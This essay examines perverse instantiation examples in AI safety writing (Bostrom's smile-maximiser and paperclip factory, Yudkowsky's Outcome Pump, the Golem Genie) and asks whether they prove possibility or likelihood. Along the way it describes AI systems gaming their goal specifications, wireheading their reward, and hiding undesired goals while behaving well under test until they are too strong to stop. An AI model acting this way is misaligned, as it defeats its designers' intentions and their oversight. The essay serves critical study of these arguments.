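# What Perverse Instantiation Examples Can Establish: Existence Proofs Versus Likelihood Claims

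## The examples and three ways to read them

Perverse instantiation is a failure in which an artificial intelligence satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defined the term this way in *Superintelligence* and supplied its standard examples. The book is about machines that greatly outperform humans in virtually every field of thought, and the examples concern what such a machine might do with a goal from well-meaning programmers.

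The first goal on his list is "Make us smile". A programmer who writes this probably has jokes and good company in mind. The machine paralyses people's facial muscles so that every face is stuck in a beaming smile, because this produces more smiling than jokes ever will. Suppose the programmers rule that out and ask for smiles without direct interference with the facial muscles. The machine then stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls those muscles, with the same result. So they drop smiles and ask for what smiles were a sign of: "Make us happy". Now the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Even electrodes, Bostrom adds, are a rather inefficient way to maximise pleasure. The machine would do better to copy human minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of the ecstasy and replay that minute for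 ever on fast hardware. (This assumes that the copies count as "us".)

He does the same with conscience and reward. If the goal is to avoid the pangs of a bad conscience, the machine removes the part of itself that produces guilt. If the goal is to maximise its own future reward signal, the machine takes control of the signal and holds it at its maximum, which he calls wireheading. Programmers can easily write the reward goal in code, which makes it more realistic than it looks. Reinforcement learning, a standard training method, sends a system a number in response to its actions and adjusts the system so that the number tends to rise.

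"Make us smile" is a goal specification, which is whatever defines a system's aim. In other systems the specification is a formula, a reward function (a rule that turns what happened into a number) or a scoring model learned from data. Smiles are a proxy, a measurable quantity that determines the system's score and stands in for what the designers want. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, described another proxy, from a task in which an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent was rewarded for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the floor, which it could also do by flipping the block over.

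The optimum of a specification is the achievable outcome that scores highest on it. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the available plan with the highest expected score, which is the average score of the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Intended goal*, a short glossary entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) distinguishes what the programmer had in mind from the maximum of the function actually in the machine. His example is a universe full of molecular smiley faces.

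In the most famous case, a machine that runs a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls the paperclip maximiser a stock example and credits it to work that Bostrom published in 2003. In the 2014 book, Bostrom counts only the excess of paperclips as perverse instantiation. He puts the factories under infrastructure profusion, his term for a machine turning everything it can reach into equipment that serves its goal.

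### The form the examples share

The idea is much older than the term. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 12*, her 2014 notes for an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, points to genies and King Midas, and to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as an early application to AI. Later writers have added more cases. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, list two from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a machine makes all people happy by killing everyone, so that nobody is left to be unhappy, or by lobotomising everyone. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, describes a machine that reduces maternal mortality by sterilising all men, and one that raises school grades by giving pupils the answers to the next test.

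All of these have the same build. There is a goal that sounds harmless, an agent that maximises it, an outcome that scores higher than the intended one, and a judgement that this outcome is a disaster. In symbols, let *U*(*x*) be the score of an outcome *x* on the specification, and *V*(*x*) its value to the people who wrote the specification. If *g* is the outcome they intended, the storyteller exhibits an outcome *b* within the machine's reach such that

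*U*(*b*) > *U*(*g*), while *V*(*b*) is far below *V*(*g*).

If we ignore uncertainty, a maximiser that can bring about *b* will not choose *g*. It may not choose *b* either, because something else may score higher, as the looped minute of ecstasy scores higher than the electrodes. So anyone who gives such an example also assumes that whatever scores above *b* is no better for us than *b*. Bostrom says that his cases are only illustrations and that the machine may find ways to satisfy the goal more fully, and he assumes that those would be perverse too.

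The plan that best satisfies a goal depends on what the machine is able to do. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the machine is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being delightful company and earning money. Once it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, that plan scores higher under the same goal specification, and the sponsor ends up as a "grinning idiot".

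The judgement that the outcome is a disaster matters more than one might expect. Wolf-Brenner complains that the phrase about violating intentions is too vague to pick out the bad cases, because people use AI largely to find solutions they have not thought of and so cannot have intended. His example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated the probability of a human playing that move at one in 10,000, and its own designers had not expected it. It would be strange to call the move a perverse instantiation of winning at Go. He also thinks that much of the trouble with "Make us smile" is that the programmers are vague. They have not settled what counts as a smile, who "us" is, or whether the machine should maximise the number, length or intensity of smiles, and a world of smiling corpses might qualify.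 He seems right about surprise, since an unforeseen solution is perverse only if *V* is low.

Sometimes an outcome has low value because of its side effects. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), a machine is meant to maximise the number of smiling humans, but microscopic pictures of smiling humans satisfy its specification even better. The pictures themselves are harmless, but making vast numbers of them would cause harm if the best way to do so were to dismantle large parts of the Earth.

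### Specifications and trained systems

Each of these examples describes the outcome that best satisfies a specification, whereas people who build or regulate AI want to know how a trained system will behave. In the examples, the machine has exactly the goal its programmers wrote down. Training instead uses the specification to score the system's attempts, and automatically adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The resulting system scored well in the situations it met during training, but this leaves open whether it maximises anything, whether what it pursues matches the specification, and whether it could ever bring about an outcome as remote as the paralysis of every human face.

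A system's behaviour may not match the optimum of its specification. A system may do well on a poor proxy without getting near the proxy's optimum. It can also go wrong when the specification is sound. DeepMind (2022) described trained systems that pursue an undesired goal even though the reward was correct. Its researchers described two hypothetical advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that has an undesired goal but is smart enough to know that its designers would penalise it for acting on that goal. Both behave the same way during training.

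Grace raises a related doubt in *Superintelligence 12*, using the analogy of a satnav. A driver who types in the wrong address gets competent guidance to the wrong place, but someone who wires the device incorrectly will more likely have a device that does nothing. Perverse instantiation resembles typing in the wrong address, since it requires the machine to remain competent despite the mistake in its goal. Grace proposes further research on whether a project that fails would probably have succeeded enough along the way for its creation to take over the world.

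### Three readings

A person may tell the smile story in the same words for any of three purposes.

The story may be an intuition pump, Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment that draws out an intuitive judgement. This was at least part of its original purpose. Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised the paperclip maximiser to expose flaws in how people conceive of superintelligence, which they tend to picture as a particularly clever maths nerd. An intuition pump succeeds if it dislodges a mistaken assumption and the judgement it draws out does not depend on an irrelevant detail of the story.

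Or the story may be an existence proof, which shows that a certain kind of thing is possible by giving an example, called the witness. Here the witness is the smile goal together with a machine that maximises it, and the conclusion is that a goal can sound harmless and still have a disastrous optimum. One witness is enough, and it can be contrived, but every part of its description must be able to be true at once.

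The boldest use of the story is to predict that the systems people actually build will fail in this way or a similar one. This is a likelihood claim, a claim about how probable an outcome is rather than whether it is possible. To support it, the teller needs grounds for giving such failures a substantial probability, given how developers build and check these systems.

Even a mathematical proof that a catastrophe is possible does not establish how likely it is. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) and proves that, under certain conditions, catastrophic proxies are possible for a wide class of tests and environments. Its discussion section concedes that an optimistic reader may take this as only an existence result. Calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a prior probability distribution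 over the proxies that might arise, which the model does not include.

### What the examples do in Bostrom's chapter 8

The smile and happiness cases appear in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?", which sounds like a question about likelihood. Bostrom answers that existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, is a "plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. He outlines an argument for this and admits that it has loose ends. The philosopher John Danaher has reconstructed the argument premise by premise in a series of essays, one of which is on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. His numbered premises make it easy to see where the examples come in.

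The perverse instantiation examples come in late. The main argument starts from the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. It then draws on two theses that Bostrom (2012) had already defended in a journal article. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The relevant one here is acquiring resources, because humans are made of useful atoms and depend on many other resources. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

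This argument doesn't require anyone's instructions to go wrong. The goals Bostrom mentions at this stage are calculating the decimals of pi, making paperclips and counting grains of sand, and the machine only has to have one of them, for whatever reason. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), which maps the book's central argument, supports the take-over scenario with the machine's superior power, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and does not include perverse instantiation among the premises.

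The perverse instantiation argument responds to what Danaher calls the careful programming objection, which holds that with enough care, programmers can ensure that the machine has only goals compatible with human flourishing and pursues them only in ways that don't threaten our existence. Danaher draws a premise from the smile cases in reply: programmers may fail to anticipate every way of achieving a goal, because human biases and filters hide options that a machine might consider perfectly sensible. "May" is strong enough here because the objection claims that care can *ensure* safety, and a handful of goals that looked safe but were not is a fair reply to that claim. Bostrom responds separately to two other objections. To the hope that developers could first test the machine in confinement, he replies that a machine with bad goals would behave well until it was too strong for anyone to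 stop. To the objection that such a clever machine would know better, he replies that it may know what we meant and still not have that as its goal.

Bostrom also uses the paperclip factory to argue against a related proposal, which is to give the machine modest goals. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, a machine that is never quite certain it has made a million has a reason to keep making more. If the goal is exactly a million, or anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000, it has a reason to keep recounting them and to keep building more computing hardware to check its reasoning. Bostrom also considers a machine that stops looking once it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success, but he says that nothing guarantees the first such plan will be sensible. Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of all this. He writes that the outlandish possibilities may or may not become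 probable once there is an advanced AI, and he finds it hard to pin down what standard of possibility such arguments should meet.

Bostrom's summary of the examples is fairly guarded. He says that many goals that seem safe and sensible at first glance turn out to have radically unintended consequences, and that *if* a superintelligence with one of these goals gains a decisive strategic advantage, humanity has lost. The examples support the claim about goals but give no reason to expect a superintelligence to gain that advantage, which he argues for elsewhere in the book.

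He takes one bolder step, about goals that are not on his list. If somebody proposes a new goal and nobody can find a perverse instantiation of it, even after thinking as hard as they can, he advises them to stay worried, because a superintelligence might find one that they missed. This advice applies to goal specifications in general, although he denies saying that the problem has no solution. He thinks people will persuade themselves that they have solved it far more easily than they will solve it. He ends his inventory of failures by calling for "grave concern" about any scenario in which a machine gains a decisive strategic advantage, but he does not quantify the danger.

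In a later interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, he said there was a prima facie concern, enough to make it worth looking in detail at what could go wrong. He based this concern on what happened to the Neanderthals after *Homo sapiens* arrived. He mentioned paperclips only in passing, as an example of a future that serves some goal we would regard as completely worthless.

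## The examples as intuition pumps

A storyteller who chooses the details of an intuition pump carefully can lead an audience to almost any judgement. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reproduces a passage in which Dennett recommends a safeguard he got from Douglas Hofstadter, which is to "turn all the knobs" on the story, varying its details to see whether it still produces the same intuition. His favourite example of a pump that is too sensitive to irrelevant details is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle wants the reader to conclude that running a program is not enough for understanding, but Dennett thinks this conclusion becomes less convincing once the reader imagines how vast and intricate the rule book would have to be.

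Sometimes changing a detail of an example changes our judgement because the detail was relevant after all. This is also useful, because it shows what the judgement depended on.

### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and cannot take instructions in English, but it has scanners and some pattern matching. He uses a photograph to identify his mother's body to the pump, then sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets futures in which the user presses the button. As the man reaches for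 it, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

The first knob is the power of the device, and here a little arithmetic helps. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of an outcome *x* without the pump, and *r*(*x*) the probability that the pump resets time if *x* happens. Only futures without a reset remain, so with the pump switched on the probability of *x* is proportional to

*P*(*x*) × (1 − *r*(*x*)).

In Yudkowsky's example, a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails makes a fair coin favour tails by 99 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary rescue is a thousand times more likely than an explosion that throws the mother clear. If the pump favours the greater distance by 99 to 1, the rescue is still about ten times more likely than the explosion. If it favours the greater distance by a million to one, the explosion becomes a thousand times more likely than the rescue.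 If the man asks only that his mother be fifty metres away within ten minutes, and every future that meets this condition has the same reset probability, the rescue remains a thousand times more likely.

So the disaster depends on how hard the device pushes, which the story leaves open. Yudkowsky's conclusion that no wish to an Outcome Pump is safe seems too strong for the device he describes. He does recognise that power matters. He opens his essay by setting aside genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, and he adds that a stronger pump could get the mother further away with a nuclear weapon, or by flinging her body out of the Solar System.

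The second knob is the wording. The man could forbid explosions by making a reset nearly certain whenever the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume, but then his mother might fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. It would be better to ask for what he wanted, which was for her to go on living, though Yudkowsky lists many things this still omits. The man also cares whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her (a giant purple monster might carry her out), whether the family dog dies fetching a fireman, and whether saving her destroys every surviving copy of a Bach fugue.

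The list is convincing, but its items get milder. If the mother escapes unhurt and the dog dies, that is still a good outcome. At least with a pump of moderate power, each sensible addition to the wish improves the worst result that is at all likely. Every wording short enough to enter during a fire will leave something out, but that doesn't make every omission fatal.

The third knob is how much the man knows. If he could foresee every path the future might take, he could rule out the explosion, the window and everything else he dislikes. But he would have to judge each path separately, so the safe wish would be enormous, what Yudkowsky calls a giant lookup table. People have much less foresight than this, and they tend to overlook plans that they would never consider carrying out. The essay gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists thought that if selection favoured groups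 with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Nobody invented this example to suit the argument, so it is better evidence than the gas main.

If we replace the pump with a neighbour, "Get my mother out of that building" becomes a good request, even though it is no more detailed than before. It wouldn't occur to the neighbour to blow the building up. He already cares about most of what the man cares about, so he can fill in what the man left unsaid.

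The story supports the claim that a short description of a goal leaves out most of what the speaker cares about, and that it works between people because the listener fills in the rest. This holds whether the pump is weak or strong, and whether the user is well informed or panicking. We can't tell from it whether a given machine will be more like the pump or more like the neighbour.

### Yudkowsky's later note

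In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had once thought it would be very difficult to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He calls this obviously false and points out that the example is not about an AI at all. He says its point concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce all the judgements a person would make. (In the essay, he describes this length as finite but not small.) He thinks the point matters within a larger argument because it bears on how much one would have to get a superintelligence to *want*, not on what it could predict or understand.

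The note fits the original text, since a mindless pump cannot misunderstand anybody. But other people used the story to make claims about what an AI would know. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling, recommends the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of an advanced AI than a super-butler. It also claims that a mind which did not evolve with us wouldn't know what not to do. Its example is baking a cake, where the list of things to avoid starts with squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas and never ends. Any current chatbot knows not to put squid in a cake, which counts against the retelling but not against the narrower claim about the length of the description.

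### The Golem Genie

The burning building example might work only because the man is in a hurry and asks for something silly. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) remove both features in a story from *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, one of several cases that they call intuition pumps, after Dennett. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and promises to return in fifty years. Humanity must then hand over a consistent set of moral principles, which the genie will enforce with great precision throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone articulates to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it, for instance by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

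They then test several moral theories. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds on a loop of bliss, much as Bostrom's machine does. For the other theories, they replace the genie with a machine of similar power. If its goal is to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If its goal is to satisfy human desires, it could probably do better by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by running a utopia for people as they are, because their desires are inconsistent and often conflict. Lists of rules do badly too, because rules can clash and cannot cover every situation.

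From this Muehlhauser and Helm infer that nobody has yet found a moral theory that would produce a universe we want if something enforced it everywhere. More generally, they conclude that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Besides the genie example, they support this conclusion with research in moral psychology and neuroeconomics. They are fairly hopeful about theories that define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

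In the Golem Genie example, unlike the burning building one, the wisher has fifty years and the whole of moral philosophy to draw on, and the wish is an entire ethical theory. The verdict is much the same, which strengthens the point about short descriptions. One weakness is that the verdict relies on the reader's distaste. A committed hedonist could accept a universe full of tiny blissful minds, so that case would prove nothing to him.

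Muehlhauser and Helm trace the bad results to two properties of the genie, its superpower and its literalness (it recognises only precise specifications and ignores common sense). Both matter, because a weak genie could not reshape the universe and one with common sense would ask what we meant. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a very powerful machine would be literal too, since common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind need not have. This is enough to show that a literal machine is possible, but they also write that unintended consequences seem likely. In an essay for the IEET, Danaher uses the thought experiment to present a version of the AI doomsday argument. The thought experiment can support the part of the argument about moral theories. But the argument also assumes that machines will resemble the genie, and the example gives no evidence for that.

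### "Merely illustrative"

Critics often respond to a story like this by fixing it. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip and another that covers the universe in smiley faces, and argues that a trivial change to the second machine's priorities would prevent the whole scenario. A reader replied that the scenarios are "merely illustrative". The reader thought one can probably guard against any specific failure, but there will be a lot of them, and nobody can expect to prevent them all by thinking up exotic disasters. Loosemore notes that the storytellers claim a machine could turn out disastrously even if its engineers tried to make it safe. He therefore considers it a bait-and-switch to answer a proposed fix by saying that the engineers might not use it.

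The reader's defence is partly fair. A geometry proof doesn't depend on the triangle a teacher draws to illustrate it, since it holds for other triangles too, but there does have to be a proof. Likewise, if the genie and the burning building are only illustrations, something else must support the claim that there will be many failures and that developers will miss some of them.

The long record of failed patches is weak inductive evidence about patches that somebody else might propose, because one side wrote that record, choosing the patches and deciding how each one failed. Nobody ran an Outcome Pump; Yudkowsky wrote that the gas main exploded, just as Bostrom decided what his machine would do when the programmers reworded their request for smiles.

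The general reasoning behind the stories is better support. A specification scores a few quantities, but people care about many more, and a system that optimizes hard for the few may push the others to terrible values if doing so raises the score. This argument doesn't depend on the details of any story, so patching an example doesn't answer it. But someone still has to establish how much a real specification leaves out, how hard a real system optimizes, and whether raising the score makes everything else worse. The stories assume the worst case for all three, which is one reason to share the doubts of Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, about relying on toy thought experiments.

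### Vivid stories and probability

Another objection is psychological, that a detailed story makes its ending feel more likely than it is. Adding detail can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged. Every case that fits a longer description also fits the shorter one, so the probability of *A* and *B* together can never exceed the probability of *B* alone.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* how readily people break this rule, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, to 142 undergraduates and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. Training helped; when 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both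 options on a scale, 36% made the mistake.

Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the AI stories. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer (a geometric mean) was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California *causing* a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman repeated the exercise that July with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete break in relations at 0.47%.

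No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions. The longer version may have reminded people of a route to the outcome that the first group had overlooked, which would explain some of the gap. In that case, the first group's figure was the worse of the two. This explanation doesn't work for the Linda result, since the same students saw both options side by side.

Later work supports the effect but suggests that it depends on the story. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) replicated a 2001 study in a preregistered experiment with 1,032 people. One group estimated that, on average, 9.87 of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. A separate group estimated that 18.80 are both bank tellers and feminists. But the effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. The average estimates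 were 18.38 for Republicans and 15.19 for people who are both Republicans and artists.

Merely imagining an event can also raise expectations of it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but predictions of the team's record showed no effect. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference in either experiment.

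A 2013 review, *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, lists Carroll's study among several with the same general finding. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a small brain-imaging study from 2015, participants rated future events they had imagined often as more plausible than events they had imagined less often (2.93 versus 2.60).

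Vivid stories have a less consistent effect on what people want done. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about their own lives after a cut in science funding (1,007 participants in the whole experiment) or an attack on satellites (894 participants). Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, but it raised support for the relevant policies by 0.16 and 0.54 standard deviations.

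This is a good reason to distrust how likely a story about a paperclip factory makes its outcome seem. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but can badly mislead anyone who uses them as the main tool for judging probabilities. One of their reasons helps the storytellers' case, because people tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps, and underestimate the chance that a careful plan will fail in one of many individually unlikely ways. So a reader might overestimate the chance of paralysed faces and still underestimate the chance that *something* goes wrong. These experiments don't show which error is larger for AI, and the claim about short descriptions doesn't depend on a probability.

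### The complaint about parables

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes heavy use of stories. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to this. They are the founders of the AI company Mechanize, and say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. By their account nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and one of the book's three parts consists entirely of a story about an AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument for expecting misaligned AI has a dialogue between two aliens of about 800 words, and over 1,400 words about a made-up company that trains an AI called Mink. They found effectively no empirical research in that chapter, and complain that the book never lays out its premises cleanly. (They do discuss six lines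 of evidence in its online appendix, which they think point the other way.)

Barnett and colleagues offer their own parable, in which a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be plotting to poison everyone, but this is implausible without specific evidence, and they think the same is true of hidden malice in a friendly AI. Dennett's test applies here too. We easily dismiss the poisoning plot because we know a lot about coworkers. If somebody had drilled the coworker for months to hand out cookies with a smile, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of a generous nature, though they still wouldn't be evidence of poison.

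*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides a little evidence about how audiences respond to the book's case. It surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk and then answered questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Either a good argument or a gripping story could have moved newcomers this way, and the survey had no comparison group to help distinguish the two.

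One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a future system logically implies certain risks, the commenter wrote, it is silly to respond that there is no empirical evidence. This is right about arguments in general, and a parable can be a good way to explain one. But it answers only half of the complaint, because a logical argument needs to state its premises explicitly. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however its developers train it, which is a strong claim about likelihood. To reach that conclusion by logic, Yudkowsky and Soares need a premise about which preferences training tends to produce, and they cannot get that from a story in which they chose Mink's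 preferences themselves.

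## The examples as existence proofs

One counterexample refutes the claim that *any* harmless-sounding goal is safe to maximise, even if a critic picked that goal to cause trouble, because the claim covers every such goal.

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Despite the forty successes before it, this one failure proves that the formula doesn't always give primes. But we can't tell from it how common failures are. The formula gives primes for more than half of the first thousand values of *n*, and primes become rarer as *n* grows.

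### Some, most and probably

People who discuss perverse instantiation can easily slide between three claims.

| Claim | What it would take to establish it |
|---|---|
| Some goal that sounds harmless has a disastrous optimum. | One example |
| Most goals that sound harmless have a disastrous optimum. | A way of counting goals, and an argument that covers most of them |
| A system that we build will probably reach a disastrous optimum. | Evidence about which goals systems end up with, how hard they pursue them, what they are able to do and what might stop them |

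The "most" claim doesn't imply the "probably" claim, because developers don't pick goals at random and might stick to the safe minority. The "probably" claim doesn't imply the "most" claim either, because developers might favour one of a few dangerous goals. Some theorems extend the "some" claim to nearly all goals within a formal model, but deriving a probability from them requires further argument.

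The examples also don't show that *no* goal is safe. That is another universal claim, and it has a dull counterexample: if a specification gives every outcome the same score, a maximiser has no reason to prefer a disaster to anything else. (It has no reason to do anything useful either.)

Someone can accept that an outcome is possible and still think it unlikely. Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 12* quote the psychologist Steven Pinker on an evil genius who builds an army of robots. The genius would have to recruit loyal and competent conspirators, and the plot would have to survive detection, betrayal and bad luck. Pinker grants that this could happen in theory, but he multiplies the probabilities of these steps and concludes that we have more pressing worries. His calculation doesn't apply to a smile-maximiser, because a perverse instantiation needs no evil genius. But anyone who disputes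 a conclusion of this kind has to dispute the probabilities.

### Four plans for more smiles

Suppose a machine's goal specification counts smiles, and there are four plans it might follow. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Smiles | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 40 | +5 |
| Better medicine | 60 | +9 |
| Constant drugging | 90 | −50 |
| Paralysis | 100 | −100 |

If the machine is too weak to drug or paralyse anyone, it can choose only between jokes and medicine. It picks medicine because medicine produces more smiles. People would want medicine too, so an observer might conclude that smiles are a good proxy. With the same goal but all four plans available, the machine picks paralysis. Its score rises from 60 to 100, while the value of the outcome falls from +9 to −100.

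An agent that goes through the plans in this order and stops at the first one with a score of at least 50 picks medicine either way. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thinks a sensibly designed mind would work like this, and cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. But the result depends on both the search order and the threshold. If the agent started at the bottom of the list, it would stop at paralysis. If it started at the top but required a score of 80, it would pick drugging.

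The witness depends on three conditions: the machine is able to paralyse everyone, training produces a maximiser rather than an agent that stops early, and the machine's goal is literally the number of smiles and nothing else. The table doesn't give the probability of any of these conditions.

Changing the conditions can change the result. Suppose training has left the machine with some aversion to doing things to people against their will, which takes *p* points off drugging and paralysis. Paralysis now scores 100 − *p*, so a maximiser picks medicine if *p* is more than 40. Or suppose the machine has no such aversion, but an attempt at drugging or paralysis succeeds only with probability *q*, and otherwise people switch the machine off before it produces any smiles. The expected scores are then 90*q* for drugging and 100*q* for paralysis, so the machine picks medicine if *q* is below 0.6.

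Someone who makes only the "some" claim can ignore these variations. The claim is about what a maximiser would do with this goal and these plans, and any scores would support it as long as paralysis ranked first for smiles and last for value. This order is believable because a face paralysed into a smile stays that way, while people stop smiling at jokes after a while.

### The agent that wants ten paperclips

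One response is to give the machine a modest goal. This assumes a new universal claim, that modest goals are safe. The smile-maximiser doesn't refute that claim, because its goal has no upper limit. *Superintelligence 12* offers a possible counterexample by simplifying Bostrom's factory, which endlessly recounts its paperclips, to an agent whose only goal is to make ten.

Suppose the goal scores 1 if there are at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and let *ε* be the probability the agent still assigns to having fewer than ten after it has apparently made ten. If it stops, its expected score is 1 − *ε*. Recounting alone wouldn't raise this score, because a check leaves a well-calibrated agent's confidence unchanged on average. The score rises because the agent can make another paperclip if it counts only nine. If recounting and repairing would cut *ε* from one in a thousand to one in ten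 thousand, the expected score rises by 0.0009. The specification includes no penalty for the extra work, so a maximiser recounts even for this tiny gain. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining doubt.

For this to go on forever, the agent's doubt must never reach zero, and the agent must always be able to reduce it further. A perfect reasoner might well meet the first condition, since its scales, cameras and memory could all be faulty. A real program might fail to meet it by accident, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant figures. With a doubt of one in a billion billion, 1 − *ε* would round to exactly 1, and stopping would score as well as carrying on.

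The example also requires that further actions carry no penalty. If the specification deducted 0.001 for each one, the agent would not do a recount that gained it only 0.0009. Grace notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should also give a machine less reason to build infrastructure. One of her readers proposed a more restricted goal: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or in any way preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader thinks this has no perverse instantiation, because anything perverse would stop the world from going on as usual. This seems right as a description of what we want, but the reader admits that an AI's original goals are not in English, and somebody would still have to turn "as usual" into a score.

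An agent that recounts paperclips in a shed forever mostly wastes electricity. It becomes dangerous only if it can take resources that people need, and if those resources would still reduce its uncertainty about the count. Under these assumptions, the example refutes the claim that a modest goal *guarantees* modest behaviour. It doesn't show that a modest goal with a penalty for further action is unsafe, which would take a different example.

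### The orthogonality thesis

The machines in these stories are brilliant planners with silly goals. If intelligence ruled out such goals, these machines could not exist and the examples would fail as existence proofs. Bostrom (2012) answers this worry in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

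"More or less" leaves room for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" is the more important hedge. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. He adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

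By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. With intelligence defined like this, the thesis is fairly easy to accept. (Whether a machine could understand an instruction and still pursue only its letter is a further question.)

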